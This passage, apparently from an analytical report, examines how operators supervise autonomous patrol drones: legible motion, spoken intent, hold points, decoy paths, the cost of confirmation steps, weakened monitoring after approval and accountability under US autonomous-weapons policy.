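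Other participants imagined a path to a known goal, then rated how well the video matched it. The direct path matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the bottle, each described a different path. One thought HERB would grasp it from above, and another thought HERB would move one joint at a time. The score depends on what the observer considers efficient, and people may have little idea what is efficient for an unfamiliar machine. A commander who has never flown a drone may not know whether a wide turn is a signal or a response to the wind.

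A second experiment, with 320 people, tested how far a robot should exaggerate its path. Legibility rose as the planner allowed larger detours, but levelled off after a moderate one. In a follow-up with 90 people, those who watched the first half of the most extreme path were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one. They were also more likely to think the robot was going to neither goal. An aircraft that swings too far west might therefore look as if it has a fault or is heading somewhere else.

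### Showing the robot's reading of the user's goal

In those experiments, the robot had its own goal rather than an order from a person. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the problem of misreading. Its software infers which object a person is steering a robot towards with a joystick, then helps move the robot there. It prefers movements that are much more likely under the inferred goal than under the alternative most easily confused with it. The same kind of likelihood ratio makes a backbrief informative.

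Twenty people steered a dot, with help from software, towards one of two objects that lay in almost the same direction. Halfway through each trial, the program paused and participants said which object they thought the software had inferred as their target. With ordinary assistance, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With moderately legible assistance they were right 96% of the time, and with the strongest version 99%. Some participants found the strongest version too assertive.

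Another 15 people used a real robot arm. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% but made the task take about 1.2 seconds (12%) longer. A 12-minute patrol flight slowed by the same proportion would take nearly a minute and a half longer.

The team did not directly test what happens when the software is confident and wrong. They warn that legible, forceful assistance could make a wrong inference easier to notice but harder to override. The 96% result shows that people can read the machine's interpretation from its motion, but it doesn't show that they would correct a bad one.

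In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people each supervised a robot arm as it tried to place 64 coloured shapes in matching holes. The robot sometimes headed for the wrong colour or missed the holes completely, and participants could push the arm to correct it. Its motion was predictable, legible or deliberately misleading. The experiment found no evidence that legible motion led people to correct the robot earlier or made them better at judging when a correction was necessary.

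Even with legible motion, people waited until the arm had travelled most of its path before correcting it. On average, 16% of the path remained when they corrected a robot that was usually right, and 4% when they corrected one that was usually wrong. They missed about 3% of the necessary corrections with the better robot and 11% with the worse one. One of the Australian results was the opposite, with people catching fewer errors when the software was more reliable. The researchers suggest that participants expected more of the better robot and gave the worse one the benefit of the doubt.

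Each group had only ten people, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit from legible motion. The robot was also slow and within reach, and waiting carried little risk. Still, this experiment is the most relevant of these to catching errors, and its result is discouraging because people may learn the robot's goal early and still not act on it until the mistake is almost complete.

### Movement compared with words

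Words are usually clearer than movement. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked them what it would do next.

| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% |
| Lights | 58% |
| Spoken phrase | 82% |
| Written phrase | 88% |

Adding a second signal that agreed with a spoken phrase, a written phrase or a light did not improve accuracy. The researchers hadn't optimised the body movements for legibility, so better ones might have worked better. The videos may also overstate how well the words work, since a street is noisier than an online survey. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*, Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) ran matching tests online and in person. They found signals noticeably less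 legible in person, especially lights.

Contradictory signals reduced trust only slightly in Cohen and colleagues' study, and the differences between conditions weren't statistically significant. So an operator might not become suspicious if the label beside an aircraft reads "upstream" while its icon moves east. Software should compare the label with the movement and raise an alert if they conflict.

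A robot can also describe its movements aloud. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) divides a robot's planned path into segments and uses language models to write a sentence about each. The robot speaks the first sentence before it moves. After that, each movement begins halfway through the sentence that describes it. Sixteen people tried this while robots fed them or moved a washcloth or a mock razor along their arms. They found the robot's intent clearer with these sentences than with stock sentences or no speech.

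Half a sentence gives a person very little time to object, although an aircraft could announce a turn a minute ahead. CoRI's models also have to infer the overall purpose from a camera image and the path, because they are not given the task. That makes the system easy to transfer between robots, but an inferred purpose could hide a misreading of the order. A drone station has the task, so it can build the announcement from the planner's settings, as it does the preview: "Turning east at Bridge 3 to patrol the north bank".

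### Groups of robots

An observer of several robots has to work out what they are doing together as well as where they are going. In *Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems*, Capelli, Santos and Sabattini (2024) put people in virtual reality among robots that were gathering at a point, holding a formation or spreading out to cover an area, and the participants could tell these behaviours apart. On the river, this might help an operator notice that the aircraft are gathering at one crossing point when the commander wanted them to cover the whole stretch.

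Kim and Follmer (2021) tested robot groups on an ordinary screen. According to Capelli and colleagues, participants viewed the group from above, and the goal was most legible when the robots converged on it. Capelli and colleagues consider the overhead view unsuitable for people who share a space with robots, but it is close to what a remote operator sees. Converging would be the wrong way to watch a river, though, because it would leave most of the stretch uncovered.

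A planner can also assign tasks so that people can more easily tell what each robot is doing. In *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022), 50 people watched teams whose division of work was either efficient or designed to reveal each robot's job. They preferred to join the teams designed to reveal the jobs. Their guesses about those jobs were less accurate early on and improved as the robots got closer to finishing, which is a drawback for anyone who needs to catch an error early.

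Drones may be better than people at reading motion signals. In *Swarm sign language*, Rey, Moras and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one drone flies a pattern and another decodes it by camera, for use when radio would reveal them or an enemy might jam it. Aircraft 4 could use something similar to learn that Aircraft 2 had to leave early. But *Waggle Dance Inspired Motion Communication for Multiple UAVs in MuJoCo* (2026) cautions that success between one pair of drones doesn't show that several observers in different positions will each decode the message.

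### Watching from a command post

Most of these observers saw the robot's body or its whole path clearly, but an operator at a command post often sees only icons on a map. If the map covers 20 km and is 1,000 pixels wide, a 300-metre bend moves the icon 15 pixels off the direct line. With a poor radio link, the icon may also jump between positions and hide the bend. The station could draw the intended route beside each icon, which would be easier to read than any exaggerated turn.

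Watching four aircraft also divides the observer's attention. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) accounts for this by dividing the cost in the formula by λ, a number that grows as the observer becomes more distracted. If λ rises from 1 to 4 in the river example, the probability at six minutes drops from 90% to about 63%, and at very high values of λ the movement conveys nothing.

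Their experiments were more encouraging than the formula. In one, 45 people repeatedly met a robot in a hallway while walking between two easels. They walked more smoothly when the robot signalled which side it would pass on than when it signalled its destination. In another experiment of the same size, legible motion still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings of the robot didn't consistently improve. These people had a reason to notice the robot because they had to avoid it, whereas an operator answering a radio call has no such reason to look at Aircraft 3.

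The hallway result also shows that different observers need different information. The commander wants to know which stretch the aircraft will watch, while a ground patrol may only want to know whether an aircraft will pass overhead. A single flight path may not make both clear.

Motion shows little about the rest of the order. All four aircraft could turn upstream at the bridge and still leave three hours too early, and nothing in their flight would show this until they left. They could ignore every barge without flying differently. Their flight doesn't show the commander's purpose either, because aircraft looking for supplies follow the same patrol line as aircraft counting trucks.

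Observers also recognise only goals they have considered. Suppose a speech recogniser transcribed "Bridge 3" as "Bridge 2", which lies farther west. An operator thinking only about the upstream stretch and the north bank could take the westward turn as a clear sign that the aircraft had understood. The legibility formula, like REVOIR, fails in the same way when the true goal isn't on its list.

### Reversible moves and hold points

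By the time movement reveals a misreading, the aircraft are already acting on it. A partial solution is for the aircraft to start with moves that are easy to undo, then wait at a hold point until the operator tells them to continue. Liu and colleagues used a similar halfway pause, which gave participants time to work out what the software had inferred.

A hold point one kilometre beyond Bridge 3 would be better than one over the bridge itself. Both routes pass over the bridge, so aircraft circling there would not show which reading they had followed. A kilometre later they have turned one way or the other, and going back takes only a couple of minutes. The other three could follow at a distance, so that only the first has to turn round. The hold point also has to come before anything irreversible, such as passing over the village.

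In the earlier invented example, the chance of error is 5%, the catch rate is 70% and an uncaught error loses 60 minutes. If a mistake caught at the hold point loses only two minutes, the hold saves 0.05 × 0.7 × 58, or about two minutes on average. But if a preview has already caught 70% of the misreadings, the remaining chance of error is 1.5% and the hold saves only 0.6 minutes. It may save even less, because an operator who overlooked the north bank on the preview could easily overlook it again.

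A hold point is therefore most useful when the aircraft must leave before anyone can check a preview. The station should also display the question the hold is meant to settle, such as "Aircraft 1 has turned east for the north bank. Continue?" Otherwise, the operator may see four aircraft near the bridge and approve without noticing which way they turned.

### When an enemy is watching

Motion that is clear to the operator may also be clear to an adversary. If an aircraft veers west early, anyone watching from the far bank can tell which stretch to avoid, and circling at a hold point gives them more time to notice. People bringing supplies south could switch to another crossing before the patrol begins.

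Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, developed a planner designed to make a path legible to friendly observers and illegible to hostile ones. The path can head towards a decoy goal or stay out of the hostile observer's sight. The researchers calculated legibility for each observer from the part of the path that observer could see.

| Situation | Path | Legibility to friend | Legibility to enemy |
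|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can avoid the enemy's field of view | Straight | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| | Planned to avoid it | 0.54 | 0 (never seen) |
| The friend sees everything the enemy sees, and concealment matters more | Straight | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| | Planned with a decoy | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the robot could stay out of the enemy's sight, its movements made its intent clearer to its friend and revealed nothing to the enemy. Misleading the enemy also misled the friend when both were watching the same ground. These scores come from a simple mathematical model of an observer in an area without obstacles, not from people. The planner also knew where each observer could see, which a drone crew often won't know. Yammanuru and colleagues add that an enemy who sees the same trick repeatedly may learn to recognise it.

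A remote operator has an advantage over the friendly observer in those simulations, because a secure radio link can send the operator the route and destination. The flight path doesn't have to signal them, so the aircraft can fly whichever route reveals least. This works only while the link is up, and it doesn't inform friendly troops who can see the aircraft but not the display.

Concealment also makes movement a less reliable check on how the machine has read the order. If the aircraft fly towards the north bank as a decoy before turning upstream, an operator who doesn't know about the decoy may think the machine has misread the order and call them back. An operator who does know may dismiss a real misreading as part of the decoy. The preview should therefore mark each decoy leg and when it ends, so that an aircraft still heading for the north bank a minute later triggers an alarm.

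## Testing whether the confirmation step is worth its cost

The break-even rule for a single order leaves out two effects that build up over a shift. Confirming every order takes time the operator needs for other work, and approving a plan may make the operator watch the flight less closely. A trial can measure both. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations Centers* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025) advises companies with self-driving fleets to treat remote assistance, which includes approval, as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it doesn't introduce risks of its own. Drone stations should treat remote assistance the same way.

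### Planting misreadings

An experiment can measure how well confirmation exposes misreadings only if operators give the orders themselves, which participants in most of the transparency experiments did not do. Operators could read a briefing (supplies may come by barge, headquarters works in UTC, nobody should fly near the village) and then order a simulated patrol in their own words. On about one order in 20, the software would change a setting before planning, for example by replacing the upstream stretch with the north bank. The preview and the flight would both follow the changed setting, so they would match each other but not what the operator intended.

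The researchers know from the briefing what each operator should have meant. Having operators write down their intentions before they see the plan would be more exact, but it would probably help them catch the error, and the trial would then overstate the catch rate.

The trial should compare no confirmation, clarifying questions, a restatement and a full preview. Clarifying questions are the hardest to test fairly because whether the software asks one depends on its confidence in its reading. If its confidence is high for every planted misreading, it will never ask about one, and if its confidence is always low, questions will look more effective than they are. The best solution is to plant misreadings the software made in earlier runs, along with the confidence it reported at the time.

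| Measurement | How to record it | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of planted misreadings that operators correct before execution | An operator who refuses every plan scores 100% |
| Needless rejections | Share of correct plans that operators refuse or change | Some "correct" plans will contain misreadings that nobody planted |
| Delay | Time from the end of the order to the first useful action | An average hides the few orders that waited longest |
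| Workload | Ratings during the shift, with heart rate and eye movements | Operators who stop reading the plans may also report low workload |
| Later monitoring | Share of planted faults during flight that operators notice | A fault that sets off an alarm tests the alarm, not the operator |

The main result should be the share of misreadings that nobody corrects in time, whether before or during the flight. Operators without a confirmation step can't catch misreadings before the flight, but they may catch many once the aircraft are in the air.

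*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) is a good model for the measurements. Oregon State University and Wing, a drone delivery company, had pilots supervise simulated deliveries in one-hour sessions of six ten-minute tasks. The researchers introduced approaching aircraft and bad weather at planned times. Pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and sensors for heart rate and breathing. They rated their workload twice in each task and answered three questions about the situation, such as whether they expected to change the system's status in the next three minutes.

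All the pilots did the session with the most drones second, so practice could have hidden some of the added difficulty. A confirmation trial should vary the order in which operators use the four methods. It should also leave some sessions free of questions, because asking operators what they expect to happen may prompt them to look.

Such a trial is slow because errors are rare. Researchers need about 40 planted misreadings per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 40%. With 40 orders an hour and 5% of them misread, that takes 20 hours per method. Distinguishing 70% from 60% takes about 350 misreadings per method, or 175 hours. Researchers will need more than this in practice, because decisions by the same operator aren't independent.

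Planting errors in 20% of orders would cut these hours by three-quarters, but people probably look harder when errors are common. A reasonable compromise is to compare all four methods with errors in 20% of orders, then run a longer test, with errors in 5% or less, that compares the best method with no confirmation.

### A quarter of the operator's hour

If an operator gives 40 orders an hour and confirming each takes 25 seconds, confirmation takes 1,000 seconds, or about 28% of the hour. If the machine misreads 5% of orders, it misreads two of the 40. A check that exposes 70% of misreadings catches 1.4 an hour, so the operator spends about 12 minutes on confirmation for each misreading caught.

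Operators who monitor the flights would notice some of those misreadings anyway. If they notice half in time, one an hour goes uncaught without the check and 0.3 an hour with it. The check therefore prevents 0.7 failures an hour and takes about 24 minutes for each one prevented. That is time well spent if the failure is a flight over the village, but not if it is a badly aimed camera. Confirming only the ten most serious orders would take about 7% of the hour.

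The delay can be much worse than 25 seconds, because requests have to wait while the operator is busy. If jobs arrive at random and each takes the same time, then

average wait = busy share × job length / [2 × (1 − busy share)]

Suppose other 25-second jobs already fill 60% of the operator's hour. A new job waits about 19 seconds on average. Confirmation raises the share of the hour filled to 88% and the average wait to about 90 seconds. A trial in which operators only check plans will miss this effect.

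### How many vehicles one person can supervise

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and drone operations, explains that US civil rules bar one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. It also describes CODE, a DARPA programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, in some trials without communications or GPS.

Researchers often estimate the possible number with a measure called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich. In its simplest form,

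fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a vehicle keeps working after the operator attends to it, and interaction time is how long that attention takes. If an aircraft works for ten minutes after a 50-second order, one operator can manage 12 aircraft. Adding 25 seconds of confirmation reduces this to eight. The times are invented, but the resulting numbers of aircraft happen to match the range of eight to 12 robots that *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* gives for earlier research.

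Sending one order to several vehicles reduces the interaction time per vehicle. The river order covers four aircraft, so its 25-second confirmation takes about six seconds per aircraft. Confirmation is also more valuable for such an order, because a single misreading sends all four aircraft to the wrong place.

Fan-out is a poor basis for deciding whether to require confirmation, because an aircraft patrolling the wrong bank still counts as active. Even if aircraft acting on misread orders were counted as inactive, a 5% error rate would reduce fan-out without confirmation only from 12 to 11.4. With confirmation, fan-out would be eight even if the check caught every error. A designer who wanted one operator to manage as many aircraft as possible would therefore remove the confirmation step, however harmful the misreadings were.

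Field trials have gone well beyond 12 vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) covers exercises at US Army urban training sites, where one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air robots. The commander's workload, estimated from body sensors, often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. Julie Adams told The Engineer, in *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, that each overload lasted only a few minutes.

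Even a few minutes of heavy workload can matter for confirmation, because orders are likely to come in bursts, for instance when trucks appear and the commander redirects several aircraft at once. Operators then have more plans to check and less time for each, so a trial should report the catch rate during the busiest ten minutes as well as the average.

The Wing study found no significant difference in overall workload between supervising 25–30 drones in flight and supervising 80–100. Workload generally stayed in the normal range, and the pilots had good situational awareness. Adams and colleagues concluded that the results "debunk" the theory that more aircraft make pilots perform worse. That conclusion is too strong, because the session with the most drones had data from only six pilots, and a sample that small can easily miss a real difference.

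The result is still plausible for Wing, whose drones respond to many unexpected events without human help. Pilots whose drones need no attention can supervise 100 almost as easily as 30. But if each delivery had needed a 25-second approval, the number of deliveries would have greatly affected the pilots' workload. Workload at a drone station therefore depends less on the number of aircraft than on how often they need a pilot's response. Rudin and colleagues recommend setting staffing ratios from measured workload or from results for the whole system. Either method would give a different ratio for a station that confirms every order than for one that confirms a quarter of them.

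### When a check does more harm than good

False reassurance can cancel the benefit of a check. Suppose again that the machine misreads 5% of orders and that monitoring catches half of these misreadings during execution. The table shows uncaught misreadings as a share of all orders.

| Confirmation step | Monitoring afterwards | Uncaught misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| None | Catches half | 2.5% |
| Catches 70% | Catches half of the rest | 0.75% |
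| Catches 70% | Stops | 1.5% |
| Catches 40% | Catches half of the rest | 1.5% |
| Catches 40% | Stops | 3% |

With the weaker check, an operator who stops monitoring lets more misreadings through than an operator with no check. The station would still look safer, because operators would catch two misreadings in every 100 orders before take-off and could point to each one.

Let d be the catch rate of the check, m₀ the share of misreadings that monitoring catches without the check, and m₁ the share of the remaining misreadings that it catches with the check. The check reduces uncaught misreadings only if

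(1 − d)(1 − m₁) < (1 − m₀)

The error rate multiplies both sides and cancels out, so the machine's accuracy doesn't affect whether the check helps. If monitoring stops completely, m₁ is zero and the check has to catch more errors than monitoring would have. If monitoring only weakens, a modest check can still help. For example, if the check catches 40% of errors (d) and monitoring without the check would catch 50% (m₀), the weakened monitoring has to catch more than about 17% of the errors the check misses (m₁).

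m₁ can fall even if the operator watches as carefully as before, because someone who overlooked "0600 local" on the preview may not think anything is wrong when the aircraft leave at that time.

The condition also overstates the check's value, because monitoring catches problems that no preview could have shown. Suppose another 3% of missions develop a fault in flight, such as an aircraft drifting towards the village, and monitoring catches half of these as well. With monitoring and no check, about 4% of missions have an uncaught misreading or fault. With the 70% check and no monitoring, the figure is 1.5% + 3%, or 4.5%. So even the better check can make the operation less safe if it stops the operator from watching.

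The check has some advantage in timing because it catches misreadings before the machine acts. If a misreading caught in flight wastes 10 minutes of coverage and an uncaught one wastes 60, monitoring alone loses an average of 1.75 minutes per order to misreadings. The 40% check without monitoring loses almost the same, 1.8 minutes. With those figures, replacing monitoring with the weak check would add little loss from misreadings, and the main danger would be that faults in flight go unnoticed.

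### Whether approval reduces monitoring

No published experiment seems to have measured how approving a machine's plan changes the way people monitor it afterwards. The nearest evidence is from Loft and colleagues' Australian experiment, where participants verified advice less often when they could see more of the machine's reasoning. This makes a drop in monitoring after approval plausible, but those participants were checking advice before a decision, not watching a plan they had already approved.

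The Wing pilots stayed engaged for an hour with highly reliable aircraft, and their eye movements showed that they looked mostly at the display of nearby air traffic. But the software assigned the deliveries, and the study didn't compare pilots who had approved flights with pilots who hadn't. The Wing pilots also knew researchers were recording them.

Approval could even improve monitoring. An operator who has seen on the preview that the aircraft should turn upstream at Bridge 3 knows what to look for and may notice a wrong turn sooner. If a check that catches 70% of misreadings also raised the share of the rest caught in flight from 50% to 60%, only 0.6% of orders would end in an uncaught misreading.

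Confirmation can also reduce monitoring without creating false confidence, because people can't watch a map while reading a plan. An operator whose other duties fill 60% of the hour has 24 minutes left for monitoring. If the operator also has to confirm 40 orders in that hour, a little over seven minutes remain.

A trial can separate these explanations by adding a group that spends 25 seconds per order on unrelated paperwork. If this group watches the flights as little as the operators who confirm plans, lost time is the problem, and the remedy is fewer or shorter confirmations. If the operators who confirm plans watch less, approval itself is probably making them complacent. The faults that researchers plant in flight, such as an aircraft straying from its route for two minutes, should be the same in every group and shouldn't depend on the order. Otherwise, a group that catches more misreadings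 before take-off will have only the difficult ones left to notice.

### Who answers for an approved mistake

An approval also leaves a record that a person agreed to the plan. In the United States, the main policy on people's role in using autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it covers the river patrol only if the aircraft carry weapons.

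The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, for example by seeing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also show the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A station could meet all these interface requirements without displaying its reading of an order.

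Another clause, closer to the problem of misreading, requires testing and training that give enough confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within limits of time and place "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't do so, it must stop or get more input from the operator. But a machine that has misread the order doesn't detect that it is outside the operator's intentions, so the misreading won't cause it to stop.

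The policy may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline in early September. No update appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. CSIS also argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. Under that definition, the rules might cover an unarmed patrol whose reports feed straight into such software.

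The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. False reassurance would weaken this monitoring and correction. A station that collected approvals but left operators no time to watch the aircraft would fit the definition poorly.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official as saying that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of AI, and that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop. The directive's text is looser. It sets out how senior officials can approve autonomous weapons and doesn't require an operator to authorise each attack. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that in June a Senate committee approved a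 draft defence bill that would require designs allowing "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. NOTUS noted that the bill didn't explain what human judgment would involve.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a person with little real control over an automated system can get the blame when it fails. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because taking the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

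The river patrol could easily produce another. Suppose Aircraft 3 loses its link, flies home over the village and crashes into a house. The log records that the operator approved the plan at 2300 with the lost-link route on the screen, but not that the operator had 25 seconds to read eight lines and had to confirm 39 other orders that hour.

Defenders of approval can reply that somebody has to answer for the flight. The commander, the manufacturer and the programmer who chose the default could each blame the others if nobody were named as the approver. Military officers also accept responsibility for outcomes they had little chance of preventing. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy, so Ramos authorised the platoon to fire.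 It fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately acknowledged to his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

Ramos uses the case to argue that people should keep making lethal decisions, though he thinks AI that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. The case is a good example of how someone can be responsible without having been obviously careless. But Ramos knew the people reporting to him and could have questioned them or held fire. An operator who must clear a queue of approvals formally has the same authority but much less chance to use it. Holding that operator responsible may satisfy the rules, but it won't make the next misreading easier to catch.

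Some operators do approve plans without reading them, and Elish's argument is no excuse for that. But a careless approval looks the same in the log as a careful one. Trial results would help investigators tell them apart. If trained operators working at the same pace catch 98% of similar errors, investigators have good reason to ask what this operator was doing. If they catch only 40%, the operator made a mistake that most colleagues would have made, and the people who designed the screen and set the pace of work bear more responsibility. To make this comparison, investigators need a record of what was on the screen, how long it was there and how many other requests were waiting.
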